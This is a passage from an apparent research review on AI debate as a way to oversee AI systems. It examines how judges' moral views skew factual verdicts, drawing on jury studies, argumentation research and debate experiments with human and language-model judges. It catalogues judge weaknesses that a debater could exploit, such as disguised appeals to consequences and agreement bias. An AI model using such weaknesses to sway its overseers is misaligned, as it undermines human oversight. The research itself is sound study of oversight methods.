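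John's case supports the opposite conclusion. In both versions, the speeding that led to the crash broke the same limit by the same amount, and only his reason for it differed. A defender of Knobe's view could say that speeding to hide drugs is a worse violation than speeding to hide a present. But if any bad feature of a person's motives can count as a feature of the act, the two accounts become very hard to tell apart.

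The death penalty essays are a bigger problem for Knobe's account. The chance that an execution kills an innocent person is a matter of frequencies, and the ordinary meaning of "how likely" does not depend on whether executions are wrong. The same is true of Joe's chance of infection in the elevator. Liu and colleagues also describe experiments by Clark and others in which students who believed a classmate had cheated on an exam reported a stronger belief in free will, which is a belief about people in general. That finding is less secure, because Monroe and Ysidron reported in 2021 that they had largely failed to reproduce it in three attempts.

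Both accounts are probably right about different questions. The ordinary meanings of "intentionally" and "caused" may include a moral judgment. A developer who wants a purely factual answer about whether a company intentionally misled its customers, or whether a drug maker caused an epidemic, would have to replace those words, for example by asking whether the directors knew the figures were wrong. The question of whether scientists can make embryo models without sperm or egg contains no such word, unless the judge misreads "can" as "are allowed to". If disapproval lowers a judge's estimate on that question, the wording doesn't justify the lower estimate.

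Many people would not see it as an error to let morality influence what they believe. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* (2021) reports three studies of how people think beliefs ought to be formed, for example when the evidence suggests that a friend is guilty of a crime. Participants treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing something that the evidence did not support. They also approved of a threshold shift, in which a morally good belief needs less evidence than a morally risky one. Telling a judge to "be objective" might therefore achieve little if the judge thinks that loyalty or decency is part of judging well.

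### What juries do when the evidence is close

Vignettes are short, and participants' answers have no real consequences. Mock jury studies, in which participants decide a simulated case, are more realistic, but their verdicts have no real consequences either. Real trials do, but researchers can't change one moral detail and run the trial again, so they usually compare the jury with the trial judge who heard the same evidence.

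For the classic study *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 trial judges what the jury decided in 3,576 criminal trials from the 1950s and what they would have decided themselves. The judges agreed with the jury 78% of the time. By Kalven and Zeisel's weighting, as recounted in Farrell and Givelber's *Liberation Reconsidered* (2010), different readings of the evidence accounted for 54% of the disagreements, and the jury's feelings about the defendant or the law accounted for another 40%.

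Under Kalven and Zeisel's liberation hypothesis, close evidence frees a jury to follow its values, and "the sentiment gives direction to the resolution of the evidentiary doubt". A jury that feels sorry for a defendant will still convict if the proof is overwhelming. If there is room for doubt, the jury will find the doubt reasonable, and may believe that it has decided on the evidence alone.

The jurors' values mostly led to leniency. When the jury and the trial judge disagreed about guilt, the jury was more lenient in 87% of cases. The psychology experiments are mainly about condemnation, so the trial data are better evidence that values affect findings of fact than that disapproval in particular does.

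The original evidence for the hypothesis is also weaker than its fame suggests. Kalven and Zeisel relied on trial judges' guesses about why juries disagreed with them. Farrell and Givelber also point out that Kalven and Zeisel apparently called a disagreement "close" when the judge gave both evidence and values as reasons for it. The link between values and close evidence would then follow from the definition.

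*Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) had better data, from questionnaires in which both jurors and trial judges rated the evidence. The questionnaires covered felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC, in 2000 and 2001. Judges and juries agreed in 75% of cases, about the same rate as half a century earlier. In 19% of cases, the jury acquitted but the judge would have convicted, and in 6% the reverse happened. The table shows how often they disagreed at each level of evidence, calculated from the paper's counts.

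| Evidence for conviction | Disagreements, by the trial judge's rating of the evidence | Disagreements, by the jury's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5 of 26 (19%) | 11 of 29 (38%) |
| Medium | 45 of 149 (30%) | 47 of 149 (32%) |
| Strong | 16 of 113 (14%) | 5 of 97 (5%) |

Disagreement was most common when trial judges rated the evidence as middling, as the liberation hypothesis predicts. When the juries' ratings were used instead, it was most common where the evidence was weak, although there were only 29 such cases. Timing may explain some of this difference, because trial judges rated the evidence before they heard the verdict and jurors rated it afterwards. Jurors who had acquitted out of sympathy might well have remembered the evidence as weak, as we would expect from the experiments on moral coherence.

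Eisenberg and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation that doesn't involve values. They think juries require more proof than trial judges do. When trial judges rated the strength of the evidence at the midpoint of a seven-point scale, they would have convicted about 65% of the time, while juries convicted about half the time. One step higher, the figures were over 90% for trial judges and nearly 80% for juries. This difference between the two groups' thresholds doesn't show that a moral view changed anyone's threshold.

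People's stated thresholds don't fit this explanation. Eisenberg and colleagues mention an older study in which Simon and Mahan asked trial judges and jurors to express "beyond a reasonable doubt" as a probability. Trial judges said 89% and jurors said 79%, so jurors ought to convict more readily. The jurors also gave almost the same figure, 77%, for the civil standard of proof, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. Trial judges put that standard at 61%. Asking a debate judge to apply a standard of proof may therefore do little unless someone first explains what it means in numbers.

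Farrell and Givelber report that Reskin and Visher studied 38 sexual assault trials in the 1980s and found that the evidence dominated jurors' decisions. Jurors' feelings about the people involved mattered only when the evidence was most evenly balanced. In 2009 Devine and colleagues published a field test of the liberation hypothesis. The seriousness of the charge, publicity before the trial and the complexity of the case affected verdicts, but only when the prosecution's evidence was ambiguous or weak. The defendant's race and attractiveness had no measurable effect, however strong or weak the evidence was.

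The field test supports half of the hypothesis. Factors other than the evidence do affect verdicts in close cases, but those factors, publicity and complexity, are hardly moral values, and the measures closest to sympathy for the defendant made no difference. Farrell and Givelber analyzed the four-city data and found that factors outside the law influenced trial judges as well as juries. They concluded that the pattern was more complex than the liberation hypothesis suggests.

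### When the law asks only for a fact

A criminal jury decides in a single verdict both what happened and whether to condemn someone for it, so a jury that lets its values influence that verdict may be doing part of its job. Some legal questions are purely factual, and these are closer to a debate judge's task of deciding whether something is possible.

Many legal theorists hold that the state should punish conduct only if it harms somebody. In *The Plasticity of Harm in the Service of Criminalization Goals* (2012), Sood and Darley asked people about behaviour that was offensive but did no obvious harm, such as going naked in public. Participants who learned that the law allowed punishment only for harmful conduct reported more harm than those who were not told of this rule. In another experiment, a man went naked in a protest about abortion, and participants found him more harmful when they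 disagreed with his message.

The rule was meant to prevent punishment based on disgust alone, but participants who wanted to punish found the harm it required. A protocol that tells a debate judge to answer only the factual question might fail in the same way if the judge knows what the answer will lead to. A judge who wants to stop embryo-model research and knows that funding depends on whether the models are feasible has a reason to find them infeasible.

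In *Cognitive Cleansing* (2015), Sood studied findings that decide whether a court may use evidence. American courts normally exclude evidence from an illegal search, but they can admit it if the police would inevitably have found it legally. In Sood's experiments, participants were more willing to admit the evidence when the defendant was selling heroin to high school students than when he was selling marijuana to cancer patients, although what he did with the drugs has no bearing on whether the police would have found them. Participants were judging what would have happened, which is close to judging what is possible.

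These participants were mostly laypeople, but sympathy can also sway trial judges, who decide such questions for a living and have to give reasons. Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie tested more than 1,800 American trial judges in *Heart Versus Head* (2015). In each experiment, they gave every judge the same legal problem but varied how sympathetic one of the parties was. In one case, a man had put a false visa into a genuine passport, and the judges had to decide whether this counted as forging an identity document. They were more lenient when he had entered the country to help his sick daughter than when he was working for a drug cartel. Sympathy had similar, generally moderate, effects in other cases.

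The visa case is about how to read a statute, not what the man did, so it is not direct evidence about findings of fact. But it suggests that training and experience are not enough to keep feelings about a person out of a technical question. Hiring experts as debate judges would probably bring some improvement at most.

### Why close cases matter most

There are two ways to explain why values show up mainly in close cases. One is Kalven and Zeisel's, in which people give their values more weight when the evidence leaves room. The other needs no liberation. Suppose that disapproval lowers a judge's probability by a constant amount *d*, whatever the evidence, and that the judge says "yes" above a threshold *t*. A judge who would otherwise have arrived at probability *p* changes from "yes" to "no" only if

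*t* < *p* ≤ *t* + *d*.

If a judge says "yes" when at least 50% sure, and bias lowers that probability by five percentage points, the verdict changes when the unbiased probability is between 50% and 55%. A judge who would have been 90% sure ends up 85% sure and still says "yes". The bias is the same size in both cases, but verdicts alone would show it only in the close one.

Alicke's results fit the constant version somewhat better. The effect of John's motive on the students' answers was not significantly different when the other driver was plainly at fault, and the effect of Starn's intention did not depend significantly on whether the poison was necessary or sufficient for the death. But failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there isn't one. If the bias is constant, a developer could measure it by asking judges for probabilities on easy questions, where the right answer is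 known, and correct for it on hard ones. If the bias grows as the evidence gets closer, that correction would be too small on the hard questions.

Debates are likely to produce close cases for much the same reason that trials do. Eisenberg and colleagues note that prosecutors don't choose cases for trial at random, so few of the cases tried have very weak evidence. In their data, trial judges rated the evidence as medium in about half of the cases. Similarly, a developer has little reason to hold a debate about something the judge could easily look up. Each debater makes the best case it can for its side and attacks the other's, and a judge who knows less than both may finish unsure whom to believe.

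This inference from courtrooms depends on how well debate works. If lies are harder to defend than to refute, as Irving and colleagues hope, the honest debater should pull ahead, and a small bias would rarely change the result. The bias would do the most damage in debates where the honest side hasn't made its advantage clear. For example, if a judge ends such a debate thinking it 53% likely that scientists can make embryo models, a slight distaste for the research would be enough to make the judge vote "no".

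## How people weigh arguments that combine fact, value and policy

Participants in the jury experiments read moral details as part of a story, but a debater can offer a moral point as an argument, and the judge then has to work out which claim it supports. Since antiquity, teachers of rhetoric have sorted disputes by the kind of question at issue. Experiments suggest that even people without training can usually see that "it would be terrible if that were true" is a poor reason to think something false. They are much worse at setting aside their own view of an argument's conclusion when they rate the argument.

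### Four questions from the ancient courts

Stasis theory is a method for finding the point on which a dispute turns. Historians usually credit it to Hermagoras of Temnos, a Greek teacher of rhetoric in the second century BC, and Roman writers such as Cicero and Quintilian passed it on. It asks four questions about an accusation:

- **Did it happen?** Ulysses pulls a bloody sword from the body of Ajax, who has killed himself, and Ajax's brother arrives and accuses Ulysses of murder.
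- **What is it?** A man has stolen a sacred object from a private house, and the court must decide whether that is theft or sacrilege.
- **Was it justified?** Orestes admits killing his mother but says that she had murdered his father.
- **Is this the right forum?** The defendant says that some other court should hear the case.

The order of the questions matters because each one usually arises only if the defendant has conceded the one before. Orestes can't argue that the killing was justified without admitting that he did it. Ulysses, who denies the killing, gains nothing by showing that Ajax deserved to die.

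For embryo models, the four questions might be whether scientists have grown them without sperm or egg, whether an embryo model is a kind of embryo, whether growing one is right, and whether this panel should decide. A judge could most easily go wrong on the question of definition. Calling something an embryo may give it moral and legal protections, so even a judge who knows all about the cells could hesitate over the word. A judge who says "scientists can't make embryos that way" may be objecting to the word "embryo" rather than denying that scientists have grown the models.

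American debate textbooks use a simpler division into propositions of fact, value and policy. "Scientists can make embryo models without sperm or egg" is a proposition of fact, "making them is wrong" is one of value, and "the government should fund the work" is one of policy. A case for a policy normally needs facts about what the policy would do and a judgment that the results are worth having. A moral objection is therefore a proper reply to the claim about funding, but it doesn't answer the claim about what scientists can do.

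### What fiat settles

In competitive policy debate, one team proposes a plan and the other opposes it. Everyone assumes that the plan will be adopted, a convention called fiat, so the opposing team can't win by arguing that a hostile committee chairman would block the bill. Ethos Debate's *The Fallacious Fiat* quotes a textbook by Freeley and Steinberg, who write that fiat lets debaters focus on whether a policy *should* be adopted and avoid irrelevant arguments about whether it *would* be.

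The Agoraphilia blog post *Public Choice Kritique* (2004) says that fiat, the convention of assuming a plan would be adopted, usually improves debates but sometimes rules out valid arguments. For example, if a plan works only if politicians keep funding it for twenty years, the reasons they would never pass it may also be reasons to expect them to abandon it.

Fiat also leaves open whether a policy would work and whether it would be worthwhile. A guide for debaters from Equality in Forensics uses a 2022 resolution that the United States should substantially increase its investment in high-speed rail. Under fiat, the debaters assume the investment is made, but the opposing team can still argue that the money wouldn't produce working trains, which debaters call an argument about workability, and that the trains wouldn't be worth the money. If that team wins, the result alone doesn't show whether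 the judge thought the railway couldn't be built or shouldn't be.

Under fiat, debaters assume a policy will be adopted and argue about whether it should be, which includes whether it could work. In a debate on funding embryo-model research, they would assume the money is granted but still argue about both the science and the ethics. To debate only whether the research can succeed, they would instead need to assume that everyone has already approved the work.

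### Possibility and conflicting goals as separate tests

The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued common patterns of argument and gave each a set of critical questions that an opponent can ask. *Argumentation Schemes* (2008), which Walton wrote with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno, describes the pattern for practical reasoning roughly as "I have a goal; this action is a means to it; so I ought to do it." The conclusion is provisional and stands until somebody asks a critical question that the arguer can't answer.

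Suppose a researcher argues that we want to understand why early pregnancies fail, that growing embryo models would help us find out, and that we therefore ought to grow them. The table applies Walton's five questions, paraphrased, to this argument.

| Critical question | Applied to embryo models | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Do we have other goals that might conflict with this one? | Would growing them conflict with respect for early human life? | Mainly moral |
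| What other actions would achieve the goal? | Could animal embryos provide the same knowledge? | Factual |
| Which of these actions is the most efficient? | Which gives results for the least time, money and harm? | Both, since someone must decide what counts as harm |
| Is it practically possible to do this? | Can scientists grow the models? | Factual |
| What other consequences would it have? | Would someone try to develop a model further, and how bad would that be? | Both |

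An opponent can defeat the conclusion that we ought to grow the models by showing either that they conflict with a more important goal or that the technique doesn't work. The first objection gives no reason to doubt that scientists can grow the models, and the second involves no ethical claim.

The scheme may also explain why people confuse these objections. Both lead to a decision not to go ahead, so someone who only has to decide what to do loses little by forgetting which one succeeded. This fits Phillips's suggestion that people save effort by considering only options that are both workable and worth doing. But a judge who only has to decide whether the models are possible needs to know which objection succeeded.

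Words like "feasible" make it harder to keep factual and moral questions separate. Southwood notes in *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness* that people treat claims about what is feasible as important to deciding what ought to be done. As the title indicates, Southwood connects being feasible with being worth deliberating about. If judges understand the word that way, some will think a wicked plan isn't feasible even though it would work.

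### Agreement and argument quality

A judge who knows which question an argument addresses still has to decide how good the argument is. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments on this by Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, published in *Cognition*. In the first, participants rated how true they thought eight political claims were, then rated an argument on each topic. The good arguments gave strong statistical or causal evidence, while the bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Participants rated the good arguments higher, but whether they agreed with an argument affected their ratings roughly three times as much as whether it was good.

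The second experiment checked whether stating their beliefs first had made people think that those beliefs were supposed to matter. Half of the participants rated the arguments first, and the results were the same.

The third experiment included arguments that contradicted themselves. For each topic, the researchers arranged essentially the same sentences in two orders, one with a left-leaning conclusion and one with a right-leaning conclusion. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each preferred the version that matched their politics. This is strong evidence that people were rating the conclusion, because little else differed.

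In two related conference papers, people's beliefs affected their ratings of arguments on a six-point scale more than the quality of the arguments did. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024), 152 Americans rated arguments that were good, inconsistent or based on authority. Moving from one end of the belief scale to the other changed a rating by 1.95 points, while good arguments scored 1.45 points higher than appeals to authority. In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025), 112 people were told to rate each argument by how well the evidence supported its conclusion. Belief still made a difference of 1.2 points, compared with 0.68 for quality. Telling a debate judge to consider only the evidence may therefore not stop the judge's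 beliefs from affecting the verdict.

These comparisons understate the importance of argument quality because they compare the full range of the belief scale with one particular gap in quality. In the 2025 experiment, each step on the belief scale was worth 0.20 points, so the advantage of a good argument equaled more than three of the scale's six steps. This advantage would probably have been larger if the bad arguments had been worse.

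Letting belief affect these ratings can be rational. Hahn and Oaksford argued in 2007 that prior belief should influence how convincing an argument seems if people reason as Bayesians, updating what they already believe in proportion to new evidence. That defence is harder to apply to the self-contradicting arguments, since the same sentences can't support both conclusions equally well.

A bigger limitation for the question of mixing is that the 2024 experiment used different kinds of claims. "Human activity is primarily responsible for climate change" is a claim of fact, "Cancel culture is bad for society" is one of value, and "Abortions should be legal in the US" is one of policy. Participants rated all of them from "extremely false" to "extremely true", and the researchers analysed them together. The results show that agreement affects how people rate arguments, but not whether moral disapproval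 has a larger effect than ordinary disbelief.

The effect also appears outside American politics. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) found it among 840 British adults who rated arguments about immigration. Language models used as judges also confuse agreement with quality, according to *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

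### "It can't be true, because that would be terrible"

Suppose one debater says that scientists can make embryo models, and the other replies that this can't be true because it would lead people to treat human life as a product. Argumentation scholars call this reply an *argumentum ad consequentiam*, an appeal to consequences to support a factual claim. It is a fallacy because a factual claim can be true even if its consequences would be bad. A similar appeal can be a sound argument about policy if the consequence would really occur.

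People do defend a belief by pointing to the consequences of giving it up, sometimes in desperation. In *And then you are left holding the baby!*, van Eemeren and Garssen (2019) repeat a story from the historian Antony Beevor about a German airman whom the Soviets captured near Stalingrad. He told his interrogators that Germans had to believe they would win, or there would be no use in going on.

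When the fallacy is obvious, most people reject it. Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2005), in *Ordinary Language Users' Assessments of Misuse of Argument Schemes*, gave Dutch secondary-school pupils short invented dialogues and asked how reasonable the last remark was, from 1 to 7. In one dialogue, a speaker doubts that the sun will ever burn up, because life on earth would then be impossible. Twelve remarks of this kind averaged 2.64, about the same as personal attacks (2.76). Twelve sound policy arguments from consequences, including one against computerising all teaching because students need social contact, averaged 5.03.

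The fallacy is often harder to spot in real arguments, because an ambiguous phrase can make a factual claim sound like advice. Van Eemeren and Garssen (2019) tested this by asking 31 adults who had never studied argumentation to rate 35 short discussions, five of each type.

| Type of argument | Average reasonableness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Open appeal to consequences for a factual claim | 2.10 |
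| Disguised appeal to consequences for a factual claim | 3.13 |
| Sound policy argument from consequences | 5.58 |
| Other sound arguments | 5.10 |

In one of the disguised examples, Sanne and Alex are discussing whether men are more rational than women. Sanne says that rationality "cannot be seen as" a male property, because that would give men an unintended advantage in job applications and promotions. Her reason is irrelevant if "cannot be seen as" means "is not", but relevant if it means "should not be regarded as", because then she is recommending a way of thinking. The phrase is ambiguous in the same way as "can" in "can scientists make embryo models?", and a debater could use it to encourage question substitution. The word "absurd" can also disguise the argument, because it can mean either false or awful. Van Eemeren and Garssen describe that version but did not include it in the experiment.

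Disguising the arguments raised their score by about one point, but participants still thought them unreasonable on the whole. The wording may not account for all of that difference. Few people have strong feelings about whether the sun will burn out, but many would like Sanne to be right, and Deans-Browne and Singmann's results suggest that they would rate her argument more generously for that reason. The researchers also say that they avoided charged subjects. That made the test cleaner, but the scores may not hold for a judge with a strong moral view.

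People can also recognise the fallacy in someone else's argument and still commit it themselves. In Liu and Ditto's death penalty experiment, purely moral essays changed what readers believed about deterrence.

### People who notice the influence and approve of it

Some people knowingly let moral considerations affect their judgments about facts. In the first study of *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, 839 people estimated what an impartial AI would conclude from a character's evidence, for example about whether an old friend had possessed cocaine. They then said what the character ought to believe, and this answer was sometimes more charitable than the conclusion they expected from the AI.

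Corey Cusimano, who ran the research with Tania Lombrozo, pointed out in PsyPost's *People think that others ought to believe what would be morally beneficial* that this shows what people approve of, not how they reason. Their next paper, *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (2023), examined how people reason. They asked 347 Americans about claims such as "God exists" and "people have free will". Participants rated their own evidence for each claim and said whether believing it would, for example, make them a better friend or more useful to society.

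When participants thought their evidence didn't favour a claim, they believed it 17% of the time. This rose to 43% for claims in the top fifth for moral value, and the participants who believed those claims generally felt justified. These cases included evidence that participants considered evenly balanced, so they may sometimes have used moral value only to break a tie. That would match the jury research, where values mattered most in close cases.

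Another of their experiments used two real studies of restaurant tipping in Houston from the 1990s, with nearly identical methods. One found that ethnic minorities tipped less than white customers, and the other found no difference. Each participant read about one of the studies. People were more sceptical of the unwelcome finding, recognised that moral concerns had influenced them, and thought they had reasoned as they should. In an AI debate, an opponent's exposing this influence might have no effect, because the judge would already know about it and think it proper.

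### Whether training would help

Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri (2022), in *Cognitive miserliness in argument literacy*, treat the ability to recognise weak arguments as part of "argument literacy". Teaching can improve general reasoning. In 2015, Philip Abrami and colleagues combined 341 results from studies of critical-thinking instruction and found an average gain of 0.30 standard deviations. But general tests of critical thinking cover many skills, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that someone has become better at noticing when a moral reply fails to answer a factual claim.

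The experiments on appeals to consequences did not compare trained people with untrained ones, so they provide only indirect evidence on whether training helps. Participants scored the open fallacy at 2.10 and 2.64 without any training, which leaves little room for improvement. Training might help more with the disguised version, where a judge could learn to ask whether "cannot" means "is not" or "should not".

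Telling people which standard to apply may also help. In *The Importance of Moral Construal* (Van Bavel, Packer and colleagues, 2012), participants rated actions as morally good or bad, or as good or bad for themselves, and could switch between these standards from one action to the next. However, both ratings are evaluations, and separating two kinds of value may be easier than keeping value out of a judgment of fact.

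There are also reasons to expect little from training. The Cultural Cognition Project suggested that people who are good at handling evidence may be better at finding evidence that suits them, and sympathy swayed the American trial judges in *Heart Versus Head* despite their legal training. Training in argument analysis would mostly help judges who mix factual and moral questions by accident, and would do less for those who, like Cusimano and Lombrozo's participants, notice the moral influence and consider it appropriate.

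## What debate experiments with human and model judges have measured

Experiments on AI debate mostly measure how often judges pick the right answer to a factual question. Newer ones also record what judges believed beforehand, and debate has corrected some mistaken factual beliefs, at least among human judges. The experiments are much less informative about moral disapproval, because none of them varied how acceptable something was while keeping the facts the same.

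### Physics problems and hidden passages

In 2019, OpenAI researchers tested debate with people in every role, mostly on conceptual physics problems with known answers. Later researchers used reading comprehension tasks, in which the judge had to answer a question about a long passage without reading all of it. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that a debate of one or two turns didn't make judges more accurate, according to a 2026 paper by Carro and colleagues.

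*Arguing for the Truth* describes an experiment by Michael and colleagues (2023) in which people wrote the debates and the judge saw only their arguments and the excerpts they chose to reveal. Judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% in a simple baseline. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

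The researchers could check the answers to all of these questions. The judge mainly lacked information, which a debater could supply with a quotation. Moral feeling could still have interfered, since a reader who dislikes a character may misjudge what the character did. Alicke's students similarly judged John's speeding by what he was hurrying home to hide. Whether moral feeling affected the judges in these experiments can't be determined from an accuracy score.

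### Judges with strong views about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues (2025) chose subjects on which people already had firm views, whereas people usually have no opinion about the contents of a passage they have never seen. Carro and colleagues consider this study the closest to their own. Rahman's team surveyed 650 people in the United States and recruited two groups of judges: a mainstream group that accepted standard scientific views of COVID-19, and a sceptical group that thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

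Judges saw a claim, for example that pregnant women with coronavirus are at greater risk of severe illness, and said whether it was true or false. They then went through three rounds with either one AI consultant or two AI debaters, commented on the arguments, and answered again. Consultancy and debate each produced 448 usable sessions.

After a debate, judges were right 70.1% of the time. Across the COVID-19 and climate claims, they were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which they heard from a single adviser. On COVID-19, debate improved accuracy over consultancy by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical judges. Part of this difference arose because mainstream judges were somewhat less accurate than sceptics in consultancy, although that could be chance (p = 0.11). The two groups were about equally accurate in debate. Debate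 also brought judges' confidence closer to their accuracy, while consultancy made them overconfident.

The comparison is a little unfair to consultancy. The researchers picked the 51 debate judges from the 68 consultancy judges, partly for their thoughtful engagement, so the debate judges had already practised on the consultancies. Careful and experienced judges would probably have done better under either protocol.

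The main limitation for studying mixing is that Rahman and colleagues sorted judges by what they believed about the facts, not by what they thought was morally right. With COVID-19 the two often go together. Someone who thinks masks are useless may also resent having to wear one. If that resentment makes the person doubt good evidence that masks work, these results would not distinguish the belief shift from an ordinary mistaken belief.

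The debaters also made few appeals to emotion. Rahman and colleagues used two language models to classify the persuasion strategies. Both detected conflicting evidence in about two-thirds of the debates but rarely found attempts to build rapport, encourage empathy or tell stories. The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether evidence can overcome a mistaken belief, but a poor test of what happens when a debater argues that a claim would be terrible if true.

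### Ten technologies that some people think don't exist

Carro and colleagues took the opposite approach and picked ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. For most of these subjects, the mistaken view is that something hasn't been done or can't be, for example that supersonic aircraft don't exist, that nobody has achieved controlled nuclear fusion, or that a black hole can't be photographed. Judges in these experiments therefore came closer to answering "is it possible?" than judges in the others.

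Each subject has ten narrower questions. One question on embryo models concerns the scientist Jacob Hanna. The true statement is that Hanna specialises in synthetic embryo models, and the false one is that Hanna studies genetic disorders that arise in early embryos. Someone who thinks embryo models are impossible should find the false statement more believable. But before seeing any arguments, judges gave the narrow answer that fitted their general view only about two-thirds of the time.

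Participants first chose between two general statements about the subject, which showed whether their general view was correct. They then chose between two narrow statements, gave their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Each person judged only one debate, so nobody could improve with practice.

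The five human experiments produced 507 judgements. The table covers the three in which each person judged alone. In the last of these, people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same technology.

| Protocol | General view at the start | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Correct | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | Mistaken | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
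| Consultancy | All | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, same question | Correct | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, same question | Mistaken | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, same question | All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, related question | Correct | 41 | 73.2% | 70.7% |
| Debate, related question | Mistaken | 48 | 31.3% | 47.9% |
| Debate, related question | All | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |

When the question stayed the same, 19 of the 92 debate judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one and only 4 switched the other way. That imbalance is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). More judges switched answers in consultancy (34 of 80), but 18 of them went from right to wrong. Consultancy also raised judges' average confidence from 57% to 73% without making them more accurate.

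The advantage over consultancy is less certain than the improvement within the debate group. The debate judges started at 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve than the consultancy judges, who started at 51%. At the end, 53 of 92 debate judges (58%) and 39 of 80 consultancy judges (49%) were right, and groups of this size could easily differ by that much by chance. The direction in which judges changed their minds is stronger evidence for debate.

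Debate more than doubled the accuracy of judges who began with a mistaken general view, although with only 45 people that change was not significant on its own. More than half of them still chose the false statement after the debate. Of the 36 who had chosen it at the start, 13 changed their answer after three rounds in which a capable model argued for the truth. Debate therefore corrected about a third of ordinary mistakes on subjects that people hardly care about, and it would be optimistic to expect more on subjects where they have moral objections.

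Carro and colleagues suggest that what judges learned carried over to related questions, because accuracy after the debate was almost the same in both debate conditions. But the score on related questions, 58.4%, was not significantly better than chance.

### Adding more judges

Several judges should do better than one if they make different mistakes. To test this, Carro and colleagues combined the answers of three people who had read the same debate without discussing it with each other. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges' votes raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

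Most of that gain comes from the debates, since the votes improved by nearly 20 points between the two stages with the same voting method. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in only two more of the 72 groups than a simple majority did. In another experiment, small groups who discussed the debate in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes did no better afterward, with accuracy going from 63.0% to 62.2%. The accuracy of people who discussed a debate with two language models went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

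Voting also did little to correct a mistake that most of a group shared. After the debate, the majority vote was right 41.7% of the time in groups where most people had started with the mistaken general view, compared with 83.3% where most had started with the correct view. A panel of judges who all object to embryo-model research might have the same problem, although the groups studied shared a factual belief rather than an objection.

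Among the debate judges whose confidence Carro and colleagues analysed, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those with confidence of at least 75. Confidence could be a worse guide to the right answer on moral subjects. Someone who feels sure about a question on quantum computers may well know something about it, but people may feel sure about a morally charged question because they care. Liu and Ditto found that moral and factual beliefs were more closely linked in people with stronger moral convictions. Giving confident judges more votes on such questions might therefore give more weight to disapproval. Nobody has tested this in a debate.

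### When judges expect the AI to be right

A judge can also have a prior belief about the AI. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a language model was correct most of the time but not always, roughly what a real supervisor would believe. In ordinary consultancy experiments, the researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer about half the time, so a judge who trusts it does badly. Here the model gave its own answer and was right on three-quarters of the questions.

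The 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first gave a probability for their own answer, then questioned the model freely and gave a new probability. Half also read two arguments by the model beforehand, one for each answer, much like a one-round debate.

Questioning the model made people more accurate, but their 71% was still below the 75% that the model scored alone. Reading both arguments made people less inclined to follow the model. Those who had read both were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong than those who hadn't, but not significantly more accurate overall. The probabilities they gave were slightly less accurate by a standard measure. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned the comparison on the model's mistakes, so it is weaker evidence than their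 main results.

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which a participant got the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning, or both. In another 20, the model simply changed its answer to the correct one and kept it.

In a second study, people checked a model's long answers by searching the internet. Afterwards they were more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. Moral feelings probably don't explain this, since few people are likely to have any about whether a chatbot is reliable. If evidence also failed to correct a judge's mistaken belief in a debate about embryo models, a researcher might blame moral disapproval for an error that came from confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what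 one already believes.

### Language models as judges

Developers would often prefer a language model as the judge because it is cheaper than a person and can judge thousands of debates. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions on their debates from eight models. The larger models already knew many of the answers. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of the other three large models changed by about three points or less. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than guessing.

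Carro and colleagues think debate works best when it gives judges information they lack, as in the experiments with hidden passages. They cite Kenton and others (2024), who found that debate was little better than answering directly when the debaters had no extra information. How much debate helps may also depend on the gap in ability between judge and debaters, since a much weaker judge can't follow the debaters and one nearly as strong has little to learn from them.

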